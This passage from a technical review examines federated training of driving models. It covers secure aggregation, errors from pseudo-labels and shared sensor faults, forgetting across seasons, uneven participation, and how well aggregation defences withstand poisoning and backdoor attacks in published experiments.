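Homomorphic encryption lets the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It takes more computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy, because it adds no deliberate noise. In a test by Gül and colleagues, encrypting every weight made training take 3.3 times as long and nearly tripled memory use, with an accuracy of 95.8%. Encrypting only the largest changes saved no time overall, because sorting the weights took as long as the encryption it avoided. The cars must be able to decrypt the total. If they all hold the same key, any one of them could expose every update by passing the key to the server.

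### A server that cannot see updates cannot inspect them

If car 3 sends 900 instead of 9, the total becomes 912. The server can detect that something is wrong but cannot identify which car to exclude, because all the masked values look random. It would not detect a less extreme false value.

Gül and colleagues also tested poisoning, with two of six clients sending harmful updates. Accuracy fell to 10.4% with plain averaging and 13.8% with full encryption. It stayed at 91.4% when the server could see the updates and discard the extreme values for each weight before averaging. Full encryption rules out that simple defence, although it did not cause the collapse. With clipping and noise, accuracy was 74.0% under attack and 80.0% without one. But a dishonest car can skip its own clipping, and a server that sees only masked values cannot check whether it did.

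**Testing groups.** *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) reveals the totals of clients' updates within small, overlapping groups. In the paper's example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If there is one bad client, it is client 1 or 4 when only the first group's model performs badly, and client 2 when both groups' models do.

In the experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four. Five clients labelled horses as deer, and without a defence the final model classified 38.4% of horses as deer. One round of group testing reduced that share to 5.3%, while overall accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 76.5%. The testing round needed about twice the usual communication. Each client also lost some privacy, because its update was hidden among four updates instead of 15.

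The server also needs labelled images that resemble the clients' data (100 in these experiments). Honest clients with unusual data can also fail the test, and the only car that drives in snow could easily be one of them. On skin images from different imaging systems, again with five attackers, the same version of the method cut the attack's success rate from 38.7% to 17.7%, but accuracy fell from 60.3% to 54.9% because it excluded too many honest clients. A gentler version kept accuracy at 61.4%, but the attack succeeded 22.7% of the time.

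A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show the server that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing the number. In *Armadillo*, each client encrypts its update and proves that neither the update's total length nor any single value in it exceeds a limit. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and adds up the other encrypted updates. A committee of several hundred clients then helps the server decrypt only the total. This takes three exchanges, compared with 9 to 13 for the best earlier protocol. With 1,000 simulated clients, the process took 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting for replies.

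Those figures are for very small models. At the largest size tested, about 16,000 values, a client needed 15 seconds per update on one core of an Apple M4 processor. The smallest YOLO detector has almost 3,500 times as many weights. If computing time and upload size grow in proportion, each update would take over 14 hours to prepare and require uploading 1.8 gigabytes. The designers regard very large models as out of scope. The method might still work for a car that trains only a small added module.

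A harmful update within the limits also passes. If the limit in the example is 10, car 3 can no longer send 900, but it can send 10 instead of 9 in every round. *Armadillo* cites a study in which a limit that 90% of honest updates met stopped nearly all attacks that rely on enlarged updates. Honest cars would have to shrink the other 10% of updates, which may well come from the cars that encountered something rare.

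In *SLVR* (2025), several servers use **multi-party computation** to jointly check hidden updates. They compare each update's size with the median and test whether it improves accuracy on other clients' data. These checks catch harmful updates that a size limit alone would miss. The method relies on the servers not colluding and on some cars having labelled images for the test, which cars mostly lack.

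**Letting the server see the updates.** *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why filtering hidden updates takes so much computation. Every comparison of two hidden numbers must take as long as the slowest case, because a faster answer would reveal something about them, and finding a median takes many comparisons. The paper's design therefore lets the server see every update. The server excludes updates that point in an unusual direction and publishes proofs that it followed the rules, which outsiders can check without seeing the updates. In tests against several attacks, the average loss of accuracy was under 4%. This design could suit a few companies that are willing to show the server their updates but want to check what it does with them. It doesn't help a driver who wants to hide an update from the manufacturer.

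## How can honest cars make the shared model worse?

A car can follow the training protocol and still send a harmful update, for instance because its camera is misaligned or its training labels are wrong. Because the update follows the protocol, the server accepts it and averages it with the others. In the next round, cars that never had the fault download the resulting global model and train from it. The error affects driving only if engineers choose that model as the release candidate, miss the error in testing and install the model in the fleet.

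Experiments on driving data have measured how much self-generated labels and forgetting can harm a model. The effects of shared sensor faults, uneven participation and simultaneous failure are largely unmeasured, so the discussion of these effects below relies mostly on arithmetic and inference.

### Labels that nobody draws

Nobody annotates images inside customers' cars, yet most of the detection studies described so far gave every client images already labelled with bounding boxes. In their 2023 Chalmers master's thesis, written at Zenseact with AI Sweden, Alexander Viala Bellander and Yazan Ghafir call this difference the labelling gap. They tried two ways to address it, each with five simulated clients.

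One was to use the car's own later path as the label, as Garg and colleagues also did. The points here were between 5 and 165 metres ahead. The training set was 1,635 images, or 327 per client. The lowest average error per coordinate was 1.95 metres with federated training, 2.12 with central training and 2.54 when each client trained alone. Federated training's small lead over central training may well be chance, since it comes from one random sample of images. Its larger lead over training alone is easier to believe, because 327 images are very few to train on.

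Path labels are easy to collect, but they record what the driver did, which may not be what the driver should have done. A driver who ignores a "no left turn" sign produces a label showing a left turn. Some scenes also have more than one correct path. Suppose a T-junction faces a wall, and half the drivers end up 10 metres to the left and half 10 metres to the right. Predicting either turn gives an average error of 10 metres, but so does every prediction in between, including straight ahead into the wall.

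Most driving is also straight. Viala Bellander and Ghafir had 47,426 usable frames of straight driving, 11,733 of left turns and 13,098 of right turns, and they balanced the three groups before training. In a real fleet, each car would have to balance its own data, and some cars would have recorded few turns.

A path label contains almost nothing about a pedestrian on the pavement, so an object detector needs another source of labels. The thesis's other approach was to let a model produce them, as "pseudo-labels". The task was to mark every pixel as road or not road. All five clients had the same 100 human-labelled images, and each had 1,000 unlabelled ones. The current model first marked the road in a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, such as a flipped or rotated one. If its average confidence over all the pixels was at least 0.99, its answer became the label for a heavily altered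 copy, with blur or false colours, so that the model learned to give the same answer under harder conditions.

The table gives the Dice loss, which is 0 when the predicted and true road areas match exactly and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

| Training | Human-labelled images | Unlabelled images | Dice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 5,100 | 0 | 0.136 |
| Central, with pseudo-labels | 100 | 5,000 | 0.151 |
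| Federated, with pseudo-labels | 100 | 5,000 | 0.156 |
| Central | 100 | 0 | 0.179 |

Federated training with pseudo-labels closed about half the performance gap between training with 100 human labels and training with 5,100. The gain is useful, but the researchers divided the images at random, so the unlabelled images resembled the labelled ones. The human labels also contained mistakes, including a motorway railing and a stone wall marked as road.

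The confidence check can also pass an image when the model is unsure about a small object, because it averages confidence over all the pixels. The images were 160 pixels square, or 25,600 pixels. Suppose an obstacle covers 200 of them, and the model is 50% sure about the obstacle and certain about everything else. The average confidence is 0.996, so the image passes and the guess about the obstacle becomes part of the label.

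### How a model teaches others to miss an object

Suppose a car trains on its detector's own predictions and keeps only boxes with a confidence above 0.5. If the detector gives a wheelchair user a confidence of 0.4, the pseudo-label has no box there. Standard detector training treats an area without a box as background, so it lowers the confidence further, say to 0.3. Other cars that film wheelchair users send similar updates, so averaging does not remove the error. In the next round, the cars label their images with a model that is even more likely to miss wheelchair users. The training loss still falls, because the model's predictions match its own labels more closely, so the server can't detect the problem from the loss. A car could leave uncertain areas out of the training, but this would not help where the model is confidently wrong.

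This loop follows from how detectors train, but no experiment cited here has traced it for a single kind of object. *Closer to Reality* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the overall effect of pseudo-labels on the driving dataset BDD100K. The server had 2,000 labelled images from cloudy weather, and the clients had 18,000 unlabelled ones from overcast, rainy and snowy weather. After each round, the server trained the averaged model again on its labelled images. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

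| Training | 3 clients | 9 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Server's labelled images only | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| Federated averaging | 0.432 | 0.448 |
| FedProx | 0.428 | 0.446 |
| FedSTO, adapted | 0.410 | 0.445 |
| FedMox, the paper's own method | 0.486 | 0.475 |

With three clients, ordinary federated averaging gained nothing from the 18,000 extra images. Even the score in snow fell slightly, from 0.429 to 0.423, although 8,000 of those images showed snow. Wrong labels are probably only part of the reason, because the clients also trained on images at half the server's resolution, and only one of the three took part in each round.

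FedMox shows that better methods can make unlabelled images useful. It gives the detector several alternative output networks and blends the previous server model, which last trained on human labels, into each new average. With nine clients, the extra output networks raised the score from 0.448 to 0.467, and the blending raised it to 0.475. FedSTO may also be better than the table suggests, because Sun and colleagues left out part of it when they froze most of the network to save memory. In *Navigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning A Semi-Supervised Federated Object Detection* (2023), which introduced FedSTO, it came close to central training with human labels for all the images.

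More cars cannot be relied on to fix wrong labels. Sun and colleagues give an upper bound on the averaged model's loss on test images:

$$L(w) \le \hat{L}(w) + d + O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \epsilon_p.$$

Here $\hat{L}(w)$ is the training loss, $d$ measures how much the clients' images differ from the test images, $n$ is the number of images and $\epsilon_p$ is the error in the pseudo-labels. Using a hundred times as many images makes the third term ten times smaller but does not change $\epsilon_p$.

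*SemiFed* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) accepts a pseudo-label only when models from several clients agree on it with high confidence. This check helps only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Three models that each miss 10% of objects will all miss the same object 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always miss the same objects. Clients in a federation start every round from the same global model, so they probably miss many of the same objects. A car would also need copies of other cars' models to run this check, which would expose the updates that secure aggregation hides.

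Self-supervised training uses no labels, so it avoids the problem of copied labels. In a common version, the software makes two altered copies of an image, and the network learns to describe both in the same way. Engineers then train the output layers at the company on human-labelled images, so a car that misses a wheelchair user cannot turn that mistake into a wrong label. The network may still learn poor features for things that cars rarely film. In 2023, Viala Bellander and Ghafir judged this approach promising but still behind training on human labels, though they did not test it.

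### Faults that many cars share

Averaging cancels errors that differ randomly between cars and keeps those that are the same. Suppose car $i$'s training puts an error of $b + e_i$ into a weight, where $b$ is common to all the cars and the $e_i$ are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the $K$ cars have equal amounts of data, the expected squared error of the average is

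$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.10, the random part of the error shrinks to about 0.01 with 100 cars and 0.001 with 10,000. An error of 0.05 shared by every car stays at 0.05 in both fleets. If only a fifth of the cars have the fault, it moves the average by 0.01, which is about the same size as the random error with 100 cars but ten times as large with 10,000.

If the factory mounted a batch of cameras 1 degree off to one side, a path label 165 metres ahead would be 2.9 metres away from where the image shows the road going, which is most of a lane's width. If a fifth of the fleet had these cameras, and every car trained until its predictions matched its own labels, a simple average would put the path 0.58 metres off. Central training could avoid this error because the loss in the thesis is the absolute distance, which is lowest at the median, and the four fifths of cars with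 correctly mounted cameras determine the median. With federated averaging, client drift can remove that protection.

A software fault in one model year could have a similar effect. If the fault made every image's timestamp 0.1 seconds late, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would record its path from a point 3 metres too far along the road, so its labels would put every bend 3 metres too close.

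Dirt on a lens hides objects much more often than it creates them, so pseudo-labels from dirty cameras would mostly err towards missing objects. Averaging across cars would keep that tendency, even though each car's dirt is different. Salty spray would also dirty many cameras in a region on the same winter day. And a car that keeps its most unusual frames for training might keep many from a smeared lens.

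A manufacturer knows each car's model year and could find out its camera batch. It could group the cars by these, average each group's updates separately, and compare the averages. This would work even with secure aggregation if the groups were large. Engineers could then investigate groups whose averages differ, though the difference might come from the roads the cars drive on rather than a fault. None of the experiments cited here put a sensor fault into part of a fleet, so the amount of damage such a fault would do to a real detector is unknown.

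### Forgetting last winter

A model can get worse even if every sensor works and every label is right. Just as NVIDIA's rotation is biased towards the client that trained last, a model that trains through the year is biased towards the latest season. If a weight ends the winter at its best winter value of 0.80, and each round moves it halfway to its best summer value of 0.20, three summer rounds take it to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.275. This overwriting is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes it in road-scene networks that train on new weather or light. A real network has millions of weights and can learn both seasons, but it usually needs to train on both together, which a car cannot do in July if it has deleted its winter recordings.

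The clearest measurements come from central training. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two planners, networks that choose a car's path from the positions of the objects around it. They trained the planners on seven groups of traffic situations, one after another. When they retrained all of one planner, PlanTF, its prediction error on the six earlier groups ended up 2.28 metres above the best level it had reached since learning them. When they trained only small added modules, the increase was 1.91 metres. Replay, which mixes a few stored examples from earlier groups into the new training, cut that to 0.05 metres with at most 3,072 stored examples, less than 1% of the training data.

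Full retraining also lowered the planner's driving score in simulation from 0.528 to 0.258. Before the updates, the planner passed 32 of 56 test scenarios. Afterwards, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed 4 that it had previously failed. Forgetting does not explain the whole drop, because much of it was already present right after the planner learned each group. No method in the main experiments measurably improved on the original planner's driving score, though replay with the second planner roughly matched it.

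The order of training mattered too. Training only the added modules lowered the second planner's driving score from 0.823 to 0.318 in one order and to 0.776 in the reverse order. A manufacturer that trains on whatever its cars have just recorded has to train on the seasons in the order they occur.

Forgetting also affects networks that predict where road users will go. In *H2C* (2025), the share of missed predictions on the first task rose by 28.76% after the network learned two more tasks without any protection against forgetting.

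There is less evidence about federated driving models. Kou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FedEMA*, trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene. Their server blends each new average with the previous global model:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \beta\, w_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\, w_{\text{average}}.$$

In one setting, $\beta$ is one third. If a weight was 0.40 and the cars' average is 0.55, the new value is 0.50. Since the cars started from 0.40, this applies two thirds of their change. The blend therefore slows forgetting, but it slows learning equally. The method also discourages overconfident predictions during training in the car.

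On the Cityscapes dataset, FedEMA scored 60.62 for intersection over union (IoU) averaged over the classes, against 56.59 for the best alternative. On the smaller CamVid dataset, it led by 0.13 points. With a second network, FedEMA was 0.2 points ahead on Cityscapes and 0.3 behind on CamVid. Kou and colleagues attribute the gains to less forgetting, but they report no separate test on earlier data. Showing that the model forgot less would require testing it on an earlier season or place before and after later training.

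Wu and Huang (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems*, studied fleets of Mars rovers that learn to recognise new kinds of terrain. Their method limits forgetting during a rover's own training by replaying stored images and protecting different layers differently. It also periodically repairs the model to reverse the slow decline that occurs over many rounds of averaging. The method improved the score by up to 31.7% over ordinary fine-tuning and up to 8.3% over the best federated alternative. The rovers had labelled images and met entirely new classes in each region, whereas cars mostly meet the same classes in different weather, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

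Replay seems the most promising remedy for cars, but it requires storing old recordings somewhere. The manufacturer could keep winter images from its own development vehicles on the server and train each new average on them, much as Sun and colleagues did with their labelled images. That would protect the model's performance only in conditions those vehicles had driven in.

### Cars that rarely take part

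The cars that train are not a fair sample of the roads. They need a suitable computer, enough power, a good connection and possibly the owner's consent. Cherukuri and colleagues note that differences in hardware, networks and power budgets often make participation uneven. If car $k$ takes part in a round with probability $q_k$, federated averaging roughly minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{q_k n_k}{\sum_j q_j n_j}\, F_k(w)$$

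instead of the average loss over the whole fleet. The two are the same if every car is equally likely to take part. A car that never connects has no influence at all, however unusual the roads it drives on.

Suppose 20% of a fleet's driving is rural, but only 5% of the training images are, because rural cars have worse connections. The server could give each rural image 4.75 times the weight of any other image, which would bring the rural share up to 20%. But this would make any faulty rural car's share of the average four times as large. The extra weight would not help if the rural cars that do connect mostly drive near towns. The manufacturer would also have to know which cars are rural, or have each car work out its own weight. Data from a car wrecked in a crash is especially hard to replace, because the car may never connect again and its last recording might have been the most useful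 in the fleet.

Rare conditions would be scarce in the training data even if every car participated equally. Cherukuri and colleagues cite a figure of about 0.01% for the share of North American driving time spent in dense fog. If 1,000 cars each trained on 60 randomly chosen images, about six of the 60,000 images would show dense fog. If drivers stay at home in fog, or the cars that meet it have no signal, there may be no such images.

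We know little about this bias from experiments because researchers usually pick clients at random, as Garg and colleagues and Sun and colleagues did. The closest measurement is probably the drop in accuracy that Cherukuri and colleagues attributed to faster clients having too much influence, but their clients had similar kinds of data.

### One model in every car

Once a manufacturer installs the same model throughout its fleet, the cars share its weaknesses. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of misreading a new kind of road marking. If 100,000 cars each had an independently developed model, about 1,000 would misread it. If they all had the same model, there would be a 99% chance that none did and a 1% chance that all 100,000 did. The expected number is the same, but a country could cope with 1,000 cars making the error much more easily than with 100,000 making it at once.

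The cars would not all fail at once, because they meet the marking at different times and with different cameras. Their failures would be closest together when they also share a trigger, such as low sun during the morning commute or the first snow of the year. This risk comes from many cars driving with the same model, whether it was trained centrally or through federated learning. Downloading a model only for training does not create it.

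If competing companies used federated learning to train one model together, their cars could become more likely to miss the same hazards. At present, a car from one maker may detect a hazard that a car from another maker misses. Suppose two cars are approaching each other in poor light, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing to detect the other. If their errors are independent, both fail once in a million meetings. If they use the same model and it fails under the same conditions in both cars, both could fail as often as once in a thousand meetings.

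## How can an attacker corrupt the shared model, and do defences hold?

An attacker who controls some of the clients can poison the global model by sending updates that damage it or teach it a hidden behaviour. Existing defences stop many attacks that only damage the model. Hidden behaviours are harder to prevent, and none of the defences that Garg and colleagues tested on their path predictor prevented one. As with unintentional errors, a poisoned global model affects driving only if the manufacturer installs it.

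### False data and altered updates

In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies the data a car learns from, and the car's own software then calculates the update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. Garg and colleagues note that an altered update can reproduce the effect of any false data. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Back to the Drawing Board* that false data cannot reproduce every altered update. Suppose one step of a network outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no false image can make it 50, but an attacker who edits the update can replace it with any number.

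In a car, the different routes would need roughly this access:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Staged scenes | A place where many cars pass | The label has to come out wrong too |
| False images or labels in the car | The car's storage, cameras or positioning signal | The car's own software still calculates the update |
| Altered updates | Control of the training software | Any limits the server sets on updates |
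| Invented cars | Credentials that the server accepts | The manufacturer's checks on each car's identity |

An attacker can stage a scene without access to any car. But if the label is the path that people drove, the attacker would also have to change how people drive past the staged object. No experiment cited here has tried this on a fleet. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) describes counterfeit satellite signals that make a car compute a false position. Path labels come partly from satellite positioning, so such signals could presumably falsify them from outside the car.

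Altering an update takes more skill, because the attacker has to break into the car's software and stay there. But a car's owner can work on it undisturbed for months, unlike an intruder in a data centre. *CARVY-FL* (2026) distinguishes between compromising real clients and adding fake ones. A manufacturer can make fake cars hard to add by giving every car its own cryptographic key. Fake clients are a much bigger problem for a phone app that anyone can install.

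### General damage or a backdoor

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on everything. A backdoor changes the model's output only when a trigger is in view. In the standard example, the model recognises ordinary stop signs but reads one with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign.

Researchers disagree about whether untargeted attacks or backdoors are worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues focus on untargeted attacks because these affect every user and can go unnoticed. A company whose model scores 80% may never learn that it could have scored 85% without the attack. *CARVY-FL* treats backdoors as the greater threat because they hardly change the model's normal performance.

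For cars, a backdoor seems a bigger worry than a large loss of accuracy. A manufacturer can compare a release candidate with older models, so it should notice a large loss of accuracy. Ordinary test images don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so a good score on them is little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### How a server can limit bad updates

Suppose five cars return changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 10 for one weight, and the 10 comes from an attacker. The mean is 2.84. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.1. The median, or middle value, is also 1.1. The server repeats the calculation for each weight.

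Now suppose the fifth car is honest and sends 3.0 because it is the only one that saw snow. The trimmed mean is again 1.1, whereas the ordinary mean would have been 1.44, so trimming has removed the snow car's extra influence on that weight. The server can't distinguish an attacker from the most useful car in the round from the numbers alone.

An attacker can also send values within the honest range. If the fifth car sends 1.2, the trimmed mean is still 1.1, while the four honest values average 1.05. The error is only 0.05, but the attacker can push in the same direction every round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) warns that such small changes add up and can make training fail. A common remedy is momentum, in which each car sends a running average of its gradients from several rounds. Honest cars' averages vary less than their single updates, so a persistent push is easier to detect.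 Momentum helps less when a car takes part only once or twice, because it has few gradients to average.

**Krum** compares whole updates instead of single weights. If the server allows for $f$ attackers among $n$ cars, it gives each update $u_i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. With five cars and one attacker, each update has two neighbours in its score. The values 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, while 10 scores about 157, so Krum picks 1.0 or 1.1. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages several updates, which wastes less of the honest cars' work. Both methods need the distance between every pair of updates, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 cars and about 12.5 million for 5,000.

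**FLTrust** compares each update with one that the server trains itself on a small set of trusted images. If the server's update is $u_0$, client $i$ gets the weight

$$c_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle u_i, u_0\rangle}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server rescales all updates to the length of its own, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a longer one, and averages them using these weights. If the server's update is (3, 4), a client that sends (4, 3) gets a weight of 0.96, and one that sends (−3, −4) gets zero. A client that sends (−4, 3), at a right angle to the server's update, also gets zero. If the trusted images contain no snow, an honest update from a snowy road could therefore easily lose most of its weight.

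In **rejection by loss**, the server tests the models on labelled images. One version, which Garg and colleagues call Loss Defence, tests each car's model separately and excludes the worst. Another, loss-function-based rejection (LFR), leaves out one car at a time, tests the average of the others, and then excludes the cars whose removal lowers the loss most.

LFR can fail when two attackers partly cancel each other out. Suppose the best value is 1.0, three honest cars send exactly that, and two attackers send 10 and −7. The average is 1.2. Removing the 10 changes it to −1, and removing the −7 changes it to 3.25, both of which are further from 1.0. Removing an honest car changes it only to 1.25, so if LFR has to exclude two cars, it excludes two honest ones, and the average becomes 1.33.

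All these methods need to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation hides unless the servers do much more computation.

### Attacks on a path predictor

Garg and colleagues tested eight defences in 2024 on the path predictor described earlier, using the Zenseact Open Dataset. About 80,000 of its 100,000 images were usable, and they used 72,000 of those for training. Four of the 40 simulated cars were malicious, and the server drew 10 cars in each of 30 rounds.

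The chance that all four attackers were among the 30 cars left out of a round is

$$\frac{30 \times 29 \times 28 \times 27}{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37} \approx 0.30,$$

so about 70% of rounds included at least one attacker. About 4% included three or four, which is roughly one round in each training run. The trimmed mean left out only two values at each end, so in such a round it could not remove three attackers who pushed a weight in the same direction.

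The researchers first tried to make the model worse overall. One attack used false path labels, another trained the model to increase its error, and a third shuffled some of its weights. Their own attack, FLStealth, also increases the error but keeps the update close to an honest one. The table gives the error on test images, averaged over the last 10 rounds of each of 10 runs.

| Defence | No attack | False labels | Increased error | Shuffled weights | FLStealth |
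|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.114 | 7.924 | 250.489 | 4.402 | 342 billion |
| Krum | 3.564 | 3.381 | 3.518 | 3.456 | 5.423 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.460 | 3.446 | 3.450 | 3.447 | 4.685 |
| LFR | 3.057 | 3.058 | 3.994 | 3.067 | 42.478 |
| FLTrust | 3.043 | 3.616 | 3.773 | 3.130 | 483.935 |
| PCA Defence | 3.260 | 3.397 | 4.737 | 3.190 | 2.2 billion |
| Loss Defence | 3.027 | 3.071 | 3.102 | 4.437 | 3.025 |
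| Trimmed mean | 3.158 | 4.015 | 7.552 | 3.178 | 3.3 million |
| LossFusion | 2.990 | 3.043 | 3.030 | 3.013 | 3.086 |

PCA Defence excludes updates that look unusual along the main directions in which updates differ. LossFusion runs LFR and Loss Defence separately and keeps whichever model has the lower loss on the server's images. LossFusion kept the error near 3 against every attack, probably because an attacker has to get past both defences at once.

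The largest average errors can mislead, because a single run in which an attack gets through can dominate the average. If nine runs ended with an error of 3 and one with 400, the average would be 42.7, close to LFR's result against FLStealth. Garg and colleagues confirm that attacks bypassed LFR only rarely. A model with an error in the millions is also not a danger on the road, because nobody would install it, though the attack would have wasted the manufacturer's training time.

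Without an attack, Krum's error was 14% higher than plain averaging's, and Multi-Krum's was 11% higher. The researchers also gave the defences an advantage by configuring them with the correct count of malicious cars, which a manufacturer would not know.

### The backdoor in the path predictor

The backdoor's trigger was a red square in the image, and the false label was a path that turned right towards its end. The next table compares the error on ordinary test images with the error on the same images with the square added. The figures are averages of five runs, with the largest differences first.

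| Defence | Ordinary images | With the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| PCA Defence | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

(The paper prints 0.33 as the difference for LFR, but its two scores differ by 0.39.)

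The trigger raised the average error only slightly, by 10% without a defence, partly because the attack changed only the last 5 of the path's 17 points. If the whole increase of 0.33 fell on those five, their average error would rise by about 1.1, presumably in metres. They are also the farthest points, starting roughly 95 metres ahead. A car that recalculates its path many times a second mostly follows the near points, so the experiment does not show how much the backdoor would change its steering.

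The table has no result for an unpoisoned model on images with the square. Some of the increase may come from the square covering part of the road rather than from the poisoning.

Garg and colleagues call Loss Defence and LossFusion effective against the backdoor because the differences were about 0.2, but later in the same paper they write that the attack evaded all the defences. Their other evidence fits the later statement better. The trigger still produced the turn in the paths predicted by models trained with Multi-Krum, which had the smallest difference of all. They also took a photograph of a road in Singapore, in which a person held up a screen showing the trigger, and compared it with a copy edited to remove the person. With the original, a model trained with LossFusion sent the car right, the opposite of the intended direction. This was a single photograph, and they don't report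 how often the trigger worked.

The backdoor evaded the defences because the poisoned model predicts well on ordinary images, so its loss on the server's data is low. The attackers also falsified only part of their data, which kept their updates similar to those from honest participants.

According to Garg and colleagues, an attacker needs to get past the defence only once, because every car then starts the next round from a model that contains the backdoor. They did not test how long the backdoor lasts after the attackers stop. Models lose some of what they learned from winter data when they later train on summer data, and honest training after an attack may gradually remove a backdoor in the same way.

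The random split of the data probably also helped the defences, because it made honest updates about as similar as they could be. In a real fleet, honest updates would vary much more, which would make a false update harder to detect.

### Defences when cars see different roads

Outlier removal relies on honest updates being close together. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, explain that when clients' data differ a lot, honest updates may already look like outliers. *SpectralKrum* (2025) makes the same point about Krum's mathematical guarantee. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) adds that removing outliers in such cases can make the model worse.

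No averaging rule can fully protect the shared model from false updates. If honest cars' updates can differ without limit, any false update could have come from an honest car on an unfamiliar road. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) states that robustness is impossible without a limit on how much clients' data differ. It also requires attackers to be in the minority.

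Some defences reduce the model's accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided a set of small photographs unevenly among 1,000 clients. With no attackers, plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, presumably because it uses only one client's update.

Attackers can make the results much worse. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested ten clients, three of them malicious, on the same ten-class set of photographs. When the clients' data differed strongly, most of the established defences often left the model no more accurate than random guessing, about 10%. The paper's own method performed better.

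*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences against backdoors on datasets that included German traffic signs. Three of the 20 clients were malicious. The table shows how often the trigger worked on the worst-affected honest client. In each cell, the first figure is for clients with similar data and the second is for clients with different mixes of signs. Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA are published backdoor attacks, and the last two adapt their triggers during training.

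| Defence | Neurotoxin | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 6% → 77% | 5% → 85% | 5% → 84% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% → 12% | 42% → 39% | 67% → 66% |
| Limit on update length | 36% → 29% | 58% → 53% | 81% → 75% |
| FLAME | 11% → 6% | 5% → 36% | 10% → 68% |
| ABALANCE | 5% → 10% | 5% → 7% | 8% → 37% |

FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the outliers and adds noise to the rest. The researchers' own defence, ABALANCE, accepts only models within a distance limit that it tightens during training. Multi-Krum gave nearly perfect protection when the clients had similar data, but almost none when they had different signs. The trimmed mean performed about the same in both cases, but it failed against IBA even when the data were similar. IBA succeeded at least half the time against 4 of the 13 defences when the data were similar and against 10 when they differed.

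These clients exchanged models directly with their neighbours and had no central server, so the results may be too pessimistic for a car maker that uses one. In a separate test on data from phone motion sensors, Bouchiha and colleagues ran the Neurotoxin attack with and without a central server. With a server, Multi-Krum and FLAME held the attack's success rate to about 16 to 21%, and the backdoor did not persist. Both defences did worse without a server. Limiting the length of updates gave weak protection even with a server.

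Most repairs for uneven data average updates before filtering them. Bucketing averages updates in small groups, while nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of itself and those closest to it. In the snow example, averaging each value with its three nearest neighbours turns 3.0 into about 1.6 and the other four values into 1.05. The trimmed mean is then 1.05, so the lone snow car still has no influence. Mixing helps more when honest updates differ in many small ways.

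Mixing also has a limited range. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), it can improve robustness when the share of attackers is below

$$\frac{\kappa}{8+9\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ describes how far the chosen averaging rule can stray from the honest mean. With $\kappa = 1$ the limit is 5.9%, and however large $\kappa$ is, the limit stays below one ninth.

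Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, report much better results on images of traffic lights. Five of 20 clients were malicious, the data were non-IID, and training lasted 200 rounds. Across seven attacks, FLTrust lost at most 0.42 points of accuracy and the trimmed mean at most 1.19. But plain averaging also scored at least 97.97% under six of the attacks, so those six were a weak test of the defences. The seventh attack planted a backdoor trigger and enlarged the malicious updates, which cut the accuracy of plain averaging from 99.74% to 51.30%. Most defences kept their accuracy under this attack, but the study reports accuracy only on ordinary images, so it does not establish that they kept the backdoor out. Two other defences, FoolsGold and CONTRA, scored only 51.20% even with no attack.

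### Ordinary objects and correct labels

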